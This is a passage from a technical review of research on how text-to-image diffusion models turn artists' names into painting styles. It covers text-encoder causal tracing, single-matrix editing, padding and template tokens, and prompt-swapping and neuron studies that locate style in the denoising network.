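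Using only the ten most similar training images can raise an artist's score simply because the artist has more images. Suppose a model ignores two artists' names and produces the same generic paintings for both, and that these paintings' similarities to each artist's works follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The ten most similar images would average about 0.48 for an artist with 20 training images and about 0.67 for one with 1,000. This could shift the threshold, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the draft used all the training images and still found a rise, and the expert's ratings don't depend on the calculation.

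CSD is also used both to select which training images count and to score the generated ones. An artist whose work CSD recognises easily may therefore get a higher count and a higher score. These errors are too small to create the overall trend, since the counts among the classical artists alone range from zero to nearly 100,000, but they could affect where the trend seems to begin.

### Training without the pictures

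Comparing artists can show that image counts and imitation are correlated, but researchers need to change the training data to show that the images cause the effect. Verma and colleagues did this on a small scale by fine-tuning a finished model on concepts it hadn't seen. The model needed about 250 images, close to the 234 they had estimated for it. However, 234 matches the draft's threshold for politicians and none of its thresholds for art styles, so this test probably involved faces.

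Data attribution, which tries to identify the training images responsible for a model's output, offers more direct tests. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024) describes one for single pictures. An attribution method selects the training images it estimates had the most influence on a generated picture, and the researchers train a new model from scratch without them. If the selection was right, the new model should be worse at reconstructing the picture. This test can show that certain images mattered for one picture, but it doesn't explain why an artist's name works across thousands of prompts.

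*GUDA* (2026) applies the idea to whole styles. It uses Stable Diffusion 1.5 and UnlearnCanvas, a dataset that shows the same categories of object in many styles. For each style under test, one model trains on the 59 other styles, while another trains on all of them and is then made to unlearn that style. The first model is the standard for judging the second, which takes less compute to make. The evaluation avoids the dataset's prompts, such as "A Dogs image in Abstractionism style", so that attribution can't rely on the style's name. That is sensible for attribution, but it leaves out the link between a style's name and its images, which is what matters here. And if the models start from Stable Diffusion's released weights, they may already have learned something about the missing style.

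Removing an artist's captioned pictures from the training data removes both examples of the style and examples of the artist's name paired with the style. Retraining on the same pictures with the name changed in the captions would separate the effects of these two losses.

Other work shows that the threshold isn't a fixed requirement for learning a style. *Opt-In Art* (2024) describes a model trained on 9.11 million image-text pairs after filtering to remove most art. Its text encoder, BERT, was trained only on text, so it may know facts about art but has never processed a painting. The researchers then teach the model a style from a small set of examples and attach it to a new word in the prompt. A few pictures can have a large effect when training concentrates on them, whereas in LAION an artist's pictures are scattered among billions of others. The filtering was imperfect. In a check of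 10,000 images from one source, 72 still contained artwork, down from 315.

*Inventing art styles with no artistic training data* (2023) presents two ways for a model to create styles without any human art in its training data. A painterly look evidently doesn't have to come from paintings, though neither method is a way to reproduce Van Gogh's style. When a user types an artist's name, some of what appears may therefore draw on what the model learned from other images.

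### What a count leaves open

Su and colleagues found that artists' names have much less effect in complex prompts. The number of training images for an artist is the same whatever the prompt, so something in the model's processing must explain the difference. Two networks could also have identical thresholds but work differently inside, with one relying on a detailed text vector for "Gogh" and the other on image layers that turn a vague vector into brushwork.

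The total number of images also doesn't explain why a name brings some of an artist's traits and leaves out others. Verma and colleagues count about 213,000 images for Van Gogh, who made roughly 2,000 works, so the same works must appear many times. If *The Starry Night* makes up a large share of the images, that could explain why its swirls appear in so many generated skies. Counting the images of each painting could test this. The counts might predict which traits appear, but they wouldn't explain how the model applies a swirl to the sky above a skyscraper.

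Two of the study's findings suggest that the text encoder affects how well a model can imitate a subject from a given number of images. First, Stable Diffusion 2.1 has higher thresholds than 1.5, even though its training dataset, LAION-5B, includes all of LAION2B-en, the dataset used for 1.5. Verma and colleagues suspect that the different text encoder in 2.1 is the reason. Second, the actor Thandiwe Newton has only 172 images under that spelling but an imitation score of 0.26, while celebrities with similar counts score 0.01 and 0.04. Another 12,177 images use the spelling "Thandie", and the encoder's vectors for the two spellings have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Images captioned "Thandie" apparently helped the model respond to "Thandiwe", so the relevant count depends on which names have similar vectors.

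## The view that the text encoder does the main work

The two spellings of Thandiwe Newton's name point to another explanation of artists' names, in which the text encoder mostly determines the style before the denoiser begins. On this view, the encoder turns "Van Gogh" into vectors that already specify a style, and the denoiser renders an image in that style. If this is right, the mechanism is in a fairly small part of the model. In Stable Diffusion 1, the encoder processes the prompt once, while the denoiser has nearly three times as many layers and runs at every step.

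### Tracing a name through the model

The best-known evidence for this view comes from causal tracing, a method researchers had used to look for facts in language models before Basu and colleagues adapted it to Stable Diffusion. It compares three runs on the same prompt, for example "airplane in the style of van gogh". In the clean run, the model generates a picture as usual and the researchers save each layer's output. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embedding of "van gogh" before the encoder processes it, so the picture no longer follows that part of the prompt. In the restored run, they add the same noise but replace one layer's output with its saved clean output. If the layer is in the U-Net, they do this at every generation step. If the style comes back, that layer's clean output carried enough information about the name to make up for the damage elsewhere.

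The measure of success is the indirect effect, so called because the name affects the picture by way of the layer:

$$\text{IE}(a)=\left|\,\text{CLIP}(x_a,c)-\text{CLIP}(x_{\text{corr}},c)\,\right|$$

Here x_a is the picture after restoring layer a, x_corr is the corrupted picture, and c is the caption. Suppose the corrupted picture has a CLIP score of 0.20 against the caption, and restoring one layer raises it to 0.28. The indirect effect of that layer for this caption is then 0.08. The researchers averaged this effect over many captions. The corrupted picture is the same whichever layer they restore, so in practice they compared layers by the restored score alone.

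To set a cut-off for calling a layer "causal", the researchers had people judge whether the picture from each restored layer matched the caption, using ten prompts of each kind. They kept the layers whose pictures matched for all ten prompts, computed the average CLIP score for each layer, and used the lowest average as the threshold for the full set.

The 560 style captions combine each of 80 everyday objects with each of seven style terms. Six of the terms are artists' names (Monet, Picasso, Dalí, Van Gogh, Leonardo da Vinci and Michelangelo) and the seventh is "baroque". So the study did test artists' names, but only very famous ones. Its CLIP scores have the weakness already described, since they may reflect the same associations with the names that the encoder has.

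### One state in the encoder, many in the U-Net

In the encoder, only the output of the first self-attention layer at the last token of the name, "gogh", passed the threshold. Restoring this state brought back the style in most cases, but restoring later layers did not. The same layer mattered for objects, colours and actions. These results were surprising because tracing in language models had pointed to feed-forward layers about halfway through the network.

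Basu and colleagues describe knowledge about styles as localised in this state. But the layer comes too early to compute much about painting. Its output at "gogh" is little more than a weighted average of the raw vectors for the tokens so far, each passed through the same matrices. It can join "van" to "gogh", and the rest of the encoder then processes the joined name. Restoring this output gives all the later layers a usable input, whereas restoring a later layer returns only that layer's own contribution and leaves everything before it damaged. So this state may be where the name's tokens are combined, while later layers retrieve the information about the style.

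In the U-Net, the causal layers were scattered, with more of them on the way back up to full resolution than on the way down or in the middle. The pattern differed for each kind of attribute. For example, the first self-attention layer was causal for style but not for objects, colours or actions.

That layer is an odd place to find a style, because it comes just before the first cross-attention layer, where text first enters the U-Net. If the clean and corrupted runs start from the same noise, the layer's output at the first step is the same in both. At later steps, it can differ only because the latent already differs. Restoring the output therefore copies in features of a half-finished picture that earlier steps have pushed towards Van Gogh. These features carry information about the style, but it reached the layer through the rest of the network in those steps.

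The cross-attention layers, where the text enters the U-Net, mostly failed the test. One likely reason is that the U-Net has sixteen of them and each receives the prompt's embedding separately, so restoring one leaves the other fifteen with a corrupted name.

Another experiment gives some evidence against the idea that the encoder does nearly everything. Basu and colleagues replaced the entire text embedding with noise at every cross-attention layer after a chosen point in the U-Net, then restored one residual layer at that point. The requested objects reappeared in their example pictures. Once the U-Net has formed the right features, it apparently does not need the text for the rest of the pass. The examples show only objects, so it is unclear whether an artist's style would also reappear.

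### Rewriting one matrix

If the effect of Van Gogh's name always depends on one early layer of the encoder, changing that layer should be enough to remove the effect. Basu and colleagues built an editing method on this idea. It changes only the layer's output matrix, the last of its four weight matrices.

Suppose the aim is to make "Van Gogh" act like the plain word "painting". Let k be the vector that reaches the output matrix at the last token of "Van Gogh", and let v be what the original matrix W′ produces for "painting". The new matrix W should turn k into v and otherwise stay close to W′. For several such pairs, this means minimising

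$$\sum_i\lVert Wk_i-v_i\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W-W'\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises failed replacements and the second penalises changes to the weights, with λ setting the balance. This is ridge regression, except that the penalty pulls the weights towards their old values and not towards zero. Because W appears only in squared linear terms, there is no need for gradual training. Setting the derivative to zero gives

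$$W\Big(\sum_i k_ik_i^T+\lambda I\Big)=\lambda W'+\sum_i v_ik_i^T$$

and multiplying by the inverse of the bracket, which exists whenever λ is positive, gives the answer in one step:

$$W=\Big(\lambda W'+\sum_i v_ik_i^T\Big)\Big(\lambda I+\sum_i k_ik_i^T\Big)^{-1}$$

With a single pair, the effect on any other input x simplifies to

$$Wx=W'x+\frac{k\cdot x}{\lambda+k\cdot k}\,(v-W'k)$$

When x equals k and λ is small, the output is almost exactly v. When x is at right angles to k, the edit doesn't change the output, and in between, it changes the output by a smaller amount. The edit should therefore mainly affect inputs that resemble "Van Gogh" at this early layer, which is roughly what happened. Removing Van Gogh left Monet intact, and CLIP scores for other concepts hardly changed.

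An edit takes less than a second, which the researchers say is 1,000 times faster than methods that retrain the U-Net. The same edit in any of the eleven later self-attention layers had no useful effect. When the researchers removed 50 artists at once, including Botticelli and Bob Ross, the average CLIP score between the pictures and the artists' names fell from 0.29 to 0.21. The same study reports a score of 0.22 between an unedited model's pictures and captions stating facts that the model got wrong, so by this measure little of the artists' influence remained.

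The most informative result is that the edit for Van Gogh did not block the prompt "Starry Night painting". The phrase shares no tokens with his name, so the edited matrix processes it much as before. The edit broke the link between the name and the style but left the U-Net able to paint in that style. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that the concepts remain in the U-Net and that a carefully optimised prompt might recover them.

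### The same test on other models

In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) repeated the tracing on newer models for style and other attributes. They found the single encoder state again in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a larger CLIP encoder than version 1, but not in SDXL or in DeepFloyd, an open model based on Imagen's design.

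The U-Nets differed too. In SDXL only about 5 per cent of layers were causal, and DeepFloyd had no strongly causal layer at all. (The study then turned to prompt swapping, a method that withholds the name from selected layers of the image network.)

In the 2024 study, Basu and colleagues conclude that a single causal state appears only when a model uses one CLIP encoder by itself. The two models without such a state are DeepFloyd, which uses T5, and SDXL, which combines two CLIP encoders. The conclusion fits the results, but it is based on only four models, two with the state and two without, and they differ in many other ways, including their denoisers.

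The way tracing works suggests why the encoder might matter. SDXL has two text encoders, so repairing the name in one leaves the other sending a corrupted version to the denoiser. Restoring the matching state in both at once would test this explanation. In T5, every position can draw on every other from the first layer, so damage to "Gogh" can spread immediately to "house" and "style", and restoring any single position could not repair it. If these guesses are right, the single state found by tracing reflects how the damage spreads as much as where the model keeps its knowledge of artists.

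The retest rules out a general rule that the name's effect depends on one early state, and with it the hope that a one-matrix edit would work in every model. The failure doesn't show that the encoder matters less in SDXL or DeepFloyd, since an encoder could contribute just as much through several states together.

### What the later layers of the encoder add

Causal tracing finds where a repair works, while *Diffusion Lens* (Toker, Orgad and colleagues, 2024) uses pictures to show what the encoder has produced by a given layer. The method takes the vectors from an intermediate layer, applies the encoder's final normalisation step, and passes them to the denoiser as if they were the finished embedding. The researchers did this for every fourth layer of the encoders in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DeepFloyd, with four random seeds per prompt, and had people and GPT-4V answer about 66,500 questions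 about the pictures.

In DeepFloyd, common animals such as the kangaroo appeared as early as layer 8 of 24. Rarer ones, such as the dik-dik, a small antelope, mostly did not appear until the top layers. Over successive layers, the pictures went from an unspecified animal to one in the right broad group, and then to the right species. The change was less gradual with Stable Diffusion's CLIP encoder. The first recognisable picture already looked much like the final one, and later layers refined it.

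The closest these tests come to artists' names is a set of 30 celebrity names. Early layers produced a person, somewhat later layers added the right gender, hair and clothes, and only the final layers produced a recognisable face. The later layers therefore seem to contribute a good deal for people's names, which is consistent with the idea that the first attention layer only assembles the name.

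Toker and colleagues didn't include artists' styles in their main experiments, though this would be easy to try. By analogy, "Levitan" might first give a painting, then a Russian landscape, and only at the end something specific to Levitan. An encoder that stopped before the last stage would lead to pictures that match the tradition better than the artist, as Frochte found for some names in FLUX. This is a guess, and the method's results could be ambiguous here because the denoiser was trained only on the encoder's final output. If a style is missing from a picture made from layer 12, the encoder may not have retrieved it yet, or may have stored it in a form that the denoiser can't use.

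### Where the name sits after encoding

The encoder outputs a row of vectors, and the name could be in any of several. To find out which ones matter, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Flow*, kept the vectors for chosen tokens and replaced all the others with vectors from a prompt that contained only padding. They then generated a picture and had a vision-language model judge whether it showed what the tested term referred to. They tested 3,891 terms from 1,053 prompts, mainly in a fast version of FLUX that uses T5.

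For 89 per cent of terms, at least one token was enough by itself to produce the right thing, and most terms had only one or two such tokens. T5 splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only the middle piece produces a pelican. Removing the tokens that weren't enough by themselves raised the share of pictures that matched the prompt from 83.5 to 87.0 per cent across 339 prompts.

With T5, the token that carries the meaning can be anywhere in the term, so an experiment that corrupts or restores only the last token of an artist's name may miss it. Kaplan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from the encoder's vectors alone which tokens are redundant, and it was right 83 per cent of the time. It is still unclear why one token carries the meaning and not another, because features such as spelling and word frequency showed only weak to moderate correlations with which token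 it was. With CLIP, and with Gemma, a language model that the image model SANA uses as its encoder, the last token consistently carries the meaning, and it is the only one that can draw on all the others. This agrees with the causal tracing result for "gogh".

They also found that one term's vectors picked up meaning from another term in 1,699 of 15,950 pairs, or 11 per cent. This sometimes causes errors, as in "a pool by a table", where the vector for "pool" comes to mean a pool table. On 110 prompts with this kind of ambiguity, replacing the affected vectors with ones encoded separately from the rest of the prompt cut the errors from 94 to 14 per cent in the fast version of FLUX, and from 79 to 20 per cent in the full version.

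A name might affect neighbouring words in the same way. If "Van Gogh" shifts the vector for "field" towards wheat fields, some of the unrequested subject matter would come from the encoder and could reach the picture without the name's own tokens. The remedy for "pool" could test this, by encoding "field" separately, inserting its vector into the prompt with the name, and seeing whether the wheat disappears. The 11 per cent figure doesn't show whether this happens, because the main experiments didn't test artists' names separately and the judge looked for visible things, so a field with slightly thicker paint would probably have counted as no effect.

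CLIP can also store the name in the end token. Its training matches images with that token's vector, so the vector has to summarise the whole caption. *Follow the Flow* describes most of the meaning in CLIP as concentrated in one summary token, with rather little in the word tokens. *Padding Tone* (2025), a study of padding tokens, reports that blanking out everything except the end token lowered the average CLIP score only from 0.34 to 0.30 in SDXL and from 0.33 to 0.31 in Stable Diffusion 2. This is compatible with the tracing result, because the encoder can combine the name's tokens at "gogh" in the first layer and pass the result to the end token in later ones. But the CLIP score relies on the same kind of summary vector, so it may also miss whatever the end token leaves out, possibly including fine brushwork.

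The main question in *Padding Tone* is whether the padding itself carries anything. The researchers generated 5,000 pictures per condition, from 500 prompts, using either the vectors for the prompt or those for the padding and blanking out the rest. They compared the results with pictures from the full embedding by a distance called KID, where lower means more alike:

| Model | Text encoder during training | Prompt vectors only | Padding vectors only |
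|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Fixed | 0.02 | 31.09 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Fixed | 0.01 | 15.74 |
| FLUX | Fixed | 0.01 | 14.52 |
| Latent diffusion model | Trained | 0.88 | 4.53 |
| LLaMA-UNet | Trained | 7.37 | 0.48 |

The padding contributed almost nothing at this stage in models whose encoder stayed fixed. When developers trained the encoder for image generation, it learned to put information in the padding. In LLaMA-UNet, which uses the language model LLaMA as its encoder, the padding alone did better than the prompt alone. So where the information from a name ends up depends partly on how the developers trained the model. A hundred of the prompts came from a category for style and format, but the study reports no separate results for them or for artists' names.

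### Text vectors that the image network rewrites

The joint attention in FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 keeps changing the text vectors, so padding vectors that carry no information when they leave the encoder can gain some later.

*Padding Tone* tests this in FLUX by blanking out either the prompt tokens or the padding before every attention block, at every step. Pictures made from the prompt tokens alone had a CLIP image similarity of 0.91 to the normal ones. Pictures made from the padding alone scored 0.72, compared with 0.46 when every text token was blank. For "a cozy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch", the padding alone gave a picture that looked cosy but didn't match the prompt well. This suggests that padding may carry some style information, but it is one example and the prompt doesn't include an artist's name.

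Newer models add another kind of token. Qwen-Image's text encoder is a vision-language model that takes input in chat format, so the software wraps the prompt in a fixed template. Five template tokens remain after the prompt, including the marker that closes the user's turn. In *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that, for short prompts averaging eight tokens, these five tokens received 76 per cent of the attention that image positions gave to text. For prompts of about 82 tokens, the share fell to 29 per cent, but a template token still received roughly seven times as much attention as a prompt token.

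Template tokens carry very little information about the specific prompt when they leave the encoder. Li and colleagues averaged the template vectors over 100 prompts and put the average into 40 other prompts. The median similarity to the original pictures was 0.99, although a few pictures changed drastically. Inside the image network, the template tokens then pick up the object's identity from the image. When the researchers stopped these tokens from taking information from the prompt, the identity of an apple was preserved, but when they stopped them from taking information from the image, it was lost within two blocks. They propose that the image tokens receive the prompt's content in the first block, the template tokens copy it from them in the second, and later image layers retrieve it from the template tokens.

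These interventions used a simplified set-up, with a single denoising step and prompts such as "An apple" and "A banana". Another result suggests that the template tokens are only part of the explanation. In each test, the researchers switched off 288 of the 1,440 attention heads for the last four fifths of generation and measured how often the pictures showed the right objects. Accuracy was 76.1 per cent for the intact model, 75.5 without the heads that attend most to the prompt, and 69.6 without those that attend most to the template. Removing 288 heads at random reduced it to 51.3. At that stage, then, the heads that attend most to the template matter more than those that attend most to the prompt, but some of the other heads matter far more. The main experiments concern objects, so they don't show whether the model processes "Van Gogh" in the same way as "apple".

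Ge, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) address style more directly in *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation*. They studied FLUX.2, which can take a reference image along with a written instruction. Their instructions, such as a request to show the capybara in the picture bathing in a hot spring, never mention the reference's style, so any style in the result must come from the reference image.

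They first checked which route the style takes. When they stopped the text tokens from reading the reference, its style disappeared from 97.3 per cent of the results. When they stopped the output image from reading the reference directly, it disappeared from only 16.4 per cent. So most of the style travels through the text tokens. They then ran two edits with the same instruction and different references, and copied text vectors from the middle of one run into the other. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a property came along:

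| Vectors copied | Colour | Style | Person's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All text tokens | 92.0 | 87.6 | 0.7 |
| Padding only | 85.0 | 82.0 | 0.0 |
| Instruction only | 0.4 | 2.9 | 0.4 |

The test treats style fairly coarsely, since it contrasts drawn characters with realistic people and animals, a much larger difference than the one between Monet and Pissarro. It is still the most direct evidence that vectors in the text stream can carry a style from one picture to another, and that padding can hold nearly all of that style.

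However, this result is poor evidence that the encoder is mainly responsible for the effect of artist names. The instruction contained no description of the style, so the encoder had no part in producing it. The image network extracted the style from the reference and wrote it into the padding. The style associated with a typed name might reach the padding in a similar way. A straightforward test would be to copy the padding from a run with the name into a run without it.

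### What the text leaves for the denoiser to do

The text encoder probably determines which artist the prompt means. That accounts for the results with the two spellings of Thandiwe Newton's name, the removal of 50 artists by editing one matrix, and perhaps some of the subject matter that names bring in. The encoder might also help explain why names have less effect in complex prompts, since CLIP's end token must represent the whole prompt in one vector. But that can't be the whole reason, because Su and colleagues found the same weakening in PixArt-Σ, which uses T5, an encoder with no token trained to summarise the caption.

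A richer embedding wouldn't explain how the model draws the brushwork. Even if the embedding held a perfect description of Van Gogh's technique, the image network would still have to fit the strokes to the forms in the picture, because in Stable Diffusion 1 the text encoder finishes before any forms exist.

A thought experiment separates the encoder's role from the denoiser's. Someone freezes a finished encoder and trains a new denoiser on captions that swap the names of Van Gogh and Monet. The encoder's vector for "Gogh" would not change and would keep all its associations, but the denoiser would learn to respond to it with Monet's broken dabs of colour, because that reduces the loss. CLIP's vector might make this harder to learn, as it already contains some information about how Van Gogh's pictures look, but the training would still push in the same direction. The same embedding can therefore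 lead to either painter's brushwork, depending on the denoiser's weights.

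## The view that a few layers of the image network control style

The U-Net, the denoising network, receives the prompt at 16 cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and at 70 in SDXL. One view is that an artist's name affects style mainly through a few neighbouring layers, so withholding the name from only those layers would remove the artist's style from the picture.

The main evidence comes from a 2024 study by Basu and colleagues, which found causal tracing unreliable in newer models. They replaced it with LocoGen, a prompt-swapping method that gives selected layers a prompt without the artist's name and all other layers the original prompt.

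### Sliding a block along the network

Take "a house in the style of Van Gogh" as the original prompt and "a house in the style of painting" as the replacement. The text encoder processes both. The researchers choose a block of m adjacent cross-attention layers, which compute their keys and values from the replacement, while the other layers use the original. The model then generates a picture from the same starting noise as before, with the swap in place at every step. The researchers do this for a set of prompts and average the CLIP scores between the pictures and their original prompts. Then they slide the block along by one layer and start again. The block they keep starts at the layer

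$$j^*=\arg\min_j\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{CLIP}\big(x_i^{(j,m)},\,T_i\big)$$

where T_i is the i-th of N original prompts and x_i is the picture it gives when layers j to j+m−1 receive the replacement. A low score means that the picture no longer matches the prompt, presumably because the style has gone. The researchers repeat the search for different block sizes and keep the smallest one that brings the score below a threshold.

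Causal tracing did the reverse, damaging the name everywhere and then repairing one layer. When the block is two layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the other fourteen still receive "Van Gogh" in full. If the style fades anyway, those fourteen can't make up for the loss of the two.

The search covers only adjacent layers because the number of other combinations grows quickly. Sixteen layers contain 15 adjacent pairs but 120 pairs in all. SDXL has 68 blocks of three adjacent layers but 54,740 possible sets of three. LocoGen would therefore miss a style that depends on, say, layers 3 and 12 together.

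Another weakness is that the score compares the picture with the whole prompt, so damage to the house also lowers it. How much this matters depends on the replacement prompt, which Basu and colleagues describe in two ways. One version keeps the object, as above, and the other is "a painting", which removes both the house and Van Gogh from the block's prompt.

### Where the layers are

The search gave these locations, counting layers from 0:

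| Model | Cross-attention layers | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16 | 2 from layer 8 | 2 from layer 6 | 2 from layer 6 |
| OpenJourney | 16 | 2 from layer 8 | 2 from layer 6 | 2 from layer 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 16 | 3 from layer 8 | 3 from layer 8 | 3 from layer 7 |
| SDXL | 70 | 3 from layer 45 | 5 from layer 15 | 5 from layer 45 |
| DeepFloyd | 22 | Depends on the prompt | Depends on the prompt | Depends on the prompt |

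("Facts" are things like who the British monarch is. The paper isn't consistent about some block sizes. For example, it gives both two and three for style in Stable Diffusion 2.1, and both three and five for SDXL.)

Layers 8 and 9 of Stable Diffusion 1.5 are the second and third cross-attention layers on the way back up to full resolution. They work on a 16 by 16 grid, so each position covers 32 by 32 pixels of the finished picture, which is too coarse to lay out individual fine strokes. Even if the artist's name has its main effect in these layers, later layers probably have to draw most of the strokes.

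OpenJourney is Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on pictures from Midjourney, and its locations are the same as in the original model. Basu and colleagues take this as a sign that the locations depend more on the architecture than on the training data. Stable Diffusion 2.1 fits this explanation less well, because its U-Net is similar but its locations for objects and facts differ. Basu and colleagues suggest that its different text encoder may be the reason.

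In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the same block controls both style and objects, and in SDXL, the layers that control style start at the same point as those that control facts. So in these two models, the layers that LocoGen finds may be ones where the U-Net relies heavily on the prompt in general, rather than ones specific to style.

In DeepFloyd, the location varied with the prompt, so no single layer controlled style. Removing Van Gogh's style required a swap from layer 12, and removing Monet's required one from layer 16. The location of facts varied too, with the President of the United States at layer 12 and the British monarch at layer 6.

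### How much of the style goes

Five people checked the results on 132 pairs of pictures, 33 for each model except DeepFloyd. Each pair showed the normal picture and the one with the swap, and the raters scored the change from 1 (none) to 5 (complete). The paper reports a 92.58 per cent verification rate, which is the share of ratings above 1, so it counts even slight changes.

For style alone, 90 per cent of the ratings were above 1, 64 per cent were at least 3, and only 14 per cent were 5, compared with 59 per cent for facts. Withholding a name from these layers therefore usually weakens the style but seldom removes it. The style pairs came from five prompts and three artists (Van Gogh, Monet and Dalí). The study reports no ratings for pictures where some other block received the swap. Those ratings would show how often people see a weaker style in any altered picture.

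Basu and colleagues then edited the key and value matrices in the chosen layers so that Van Gogh's name would have the same effect as "a painting", using the same kind of one-step formula as in their text-encoder edit. In their examples, the characteristic brushstrokes disappeared, and sometimes so did the patterns in the sky. The CLIP score for style fell most in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and OpenJourney and less in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL. In DeepFloyd, the edit produced pictures that made no sense. The edit changes how the layers respond to the last token of the name, and the researchers suspect that this isn't enough with DeepFloyd's T5 text encoder, where later tokens can also carry information about the name.

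### Down to single neurons

In the same study, the researchers tried to narrow the location further. In layers 8 and 9 of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the key and the value for each token consist of 1,280 numbers, which they call neurons. They computed these for prompts with an artist's name and for the same prompts without it. They then ranked the neurons by how much they differed between the two groups, relative to the spread within each, and switched off the highest-ranked ones during generation.

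Basu and colleagues tested six artists: Van Gogh, Monet, Dalí, Picasso and the contemporary painters Jeremy Mann and Greg Rutkowski, with eight to eleven prompts for each. Switching off 50 or 100 neurons made the pictures match the phrase "style of" the artist less closely, as measured by CLIP score. Switching off 100 weakened the style more but also lowered the quality of the pictures. Basu and colleagues explain that the same neurons may carry other visual attributes. They don't report results for switching off 50 random neurons, so some of the drop in CLIP score could come from general damage to the network.

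Another limitation of the result is that keys and values depend only on the text. The ranking therefore shows which numbers carry the name into the layer, but not what the image network does with them.

### Attention to the name

Tang, Krinsky and Bharati (2025), in *StyleProtect*, wanted to alter artworks slightly so that a model fine-tuned on them would fail to learn the artist's style. They looked for style-sensitive layers because working with a few layers takes less computation than working with the whole network. They generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5 from prompts that combined 30 artists' names with five everyday objects, such as a dog or a car. At each of the 16 cross-attention layers, they then compared the average attention to the artist's name with the attention to the object.

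The middle layers, 5 to 9 in LocoGen's numbering, responded more to the name than to the object, and the gap was largest at layer 9. This range includes both layers that LocoGen found. It is encouraging that two different methods agree, and this result covers more artists than LocoGen did. But a high attention weight shows only that a layer takes in a lot of the name's value vector, and the vector may have little effect on the picture.

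Tang and colleagues offer two further pieces of evidence, both rather weak. The first is that the attention maps for the name resemble the picture's CSD vector most in the middle layers. To compare them, the researchers flattened each map and resampled it to 768 numbers, the length of a CSD vector. But the order of the numbers in a CSD vector has nothing to do with positions in a picture, so it is hard to say what a similarity between the two would mean.

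The protection was also tested with different choices of layers. The method uses the four layers with the largest gaps between name and object, and the resulting imitations had a CSD similarity of 0.23 to the artists' works, where lower means better protection. The similarity was 0.25 with only layer 9, 0.24 with the five middle layers, and 0.28 without protection. On a second measure of style, layer 9 alone did best. These differences are small, and there was no test with layers that respond weakly to style.

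### Turning a style off and telling artists apart

LocoGen identified the same layers, 8 and 9, for Van Gogh and Monet in Stable Diffusion 1.5. These layers may contain what the U-Net has learned about both painters, or they may only determine how far a picture departs from a generic painting, while other layers determine whose style it moves towards. In either case, withholding either name from layers 8 and 9 would give a generic painting, so LocoGen would identify the same layers.

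The neuron test has the same gap. It compares prompts that contain an artist's name with prompts that contain none, so the top neurons could respond to any artist's name. Comparing the top neurons for Monet and Van Gogh would help to settle this. If the two lists are nearly identical, the neurons signal that the prompt names an artist but do little to identify which one.

A more direct experiment would give layers 8 and 9 Monet's name and leave Van Gogh's everywhere else. The choice between the two painters would take effect at those layers if the house came out as a Monet, but not if it came out as a weak Van Gogh or a generic painting. Basu and colleagues ran this kind of test for facts, giving the block "Joe Biden" in place of "President of the United States" and measuring whether Biden appeared. For style, they always used a plain painting as the replacement.

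### Influential layers in diffusion transformers

FLUX uses joint attention instead of cross-attention, so researchers study each of its 57 blocks as a whole. Text and image have separate weights in the first 19 blocks and share weights in the other 38.

*SplitFlux* (2025) describes a test that comes closer to the Monet experiment. Chosen blocks of FLUX received a second prompt with different content or a different style, and an automatic judge checked whether the picture followed it:

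| Blocks that received the second prompt | Content followed it | Style followed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | 0% | 0% |
| 20–57 | 100% | 100% |
| 20–29 | 100% | 0% |
| 30–57 | 0% | 95% |

This is stronger evidence than a style that fades, because the second prompt's style appears in the image. It also separates content from style more cleanly than LocoGen did. But blocks 30 to 57 are half the network, which is more than "a few layers". The 95 per cent figure covers a set of style prompts as a whole, so it doesn't show whether one artist's name acts in the same blocks as another's.

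*AnyStyle* (2026) also reports that the early shared-weight blocks of FLUX mainly capture structure and the later ones style, this time for styles taken from reference pictures instead of artists' names. However, it found that an add-on trained for content in the early blocks and another trained for style in the later ones still interfered with each other.

Most other work on influential layers is about attributes besides style. *TexTailor* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 633 prompts about colour, shape and spatial relations. It tested one block at a time in Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX and Qwen-Image by removing the block, replacing its text vectors with zeros, or doubling those vectors. Removing a middle block usually did little harm, but zeroing the text vectors did more, especially in the first 20 or so blocks.

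In *SplitFlux*, a different prompt in the first 19 blocks changed nothing, but the later blocks still received the original prompt. Blanking out the text vectors early can also deprive the later blocks of the prompt, because the vectors pass from block to block. Both results would make sense if the later blocks are the ones that use the text.

*TexTailor* also found that the curves for colour, shape and spatial relations looked much alike, with the same blocks mattering for all three. So an experiment that tests only style and finds an influential block can't rule out that the block is equally influential for everything else.

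The influential layers also change with the test. *FAIRFLOW* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied gender and race in pictures of people at work. It ran pairs of prompts that named the same occupation but a different gender or race, copied the image vectors at one layer from one run into the other, and measured how far the second picture moved towards the first. Layers 2, 18, 26 and 54 stood out in FLUX, and layers 0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22 in Stable Diffusion 3. *Seg4Diff* (2025) tested how well a layer's attention outlines the objects in a picture, and identified layers 12 and 17 in FLUX and layer 9 in Stable Diffusion 3.

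Neither study tested artists' names, and the method in *FAIRFLOW* would need changing to test them. It copies vectors only early in generation, on the assumption that the model determines high-level attributes such as gender and race early and fine texture later. The model may well determine an artist's brushwork later too.

### A thousand artists

In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) tested artists' names on a far larger scale than LocoGen. They used 1,108 artists from the online encyclopedia WikiArt, along with celebrities, landmarks and other categories. They studied FLUX and two transformers that keep cross-attention, PixArt-α and SANA.

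Instead of sliding a block along, they ranked all the blocks by how much the name contributes to the picture at each. For text token j and image position i, the contribution is

$$\text{cont}_{i,j}=\Big\lVert\sum_h a^h_{i,j}\,v^h_j\,W^h_o\Big\rVert$$

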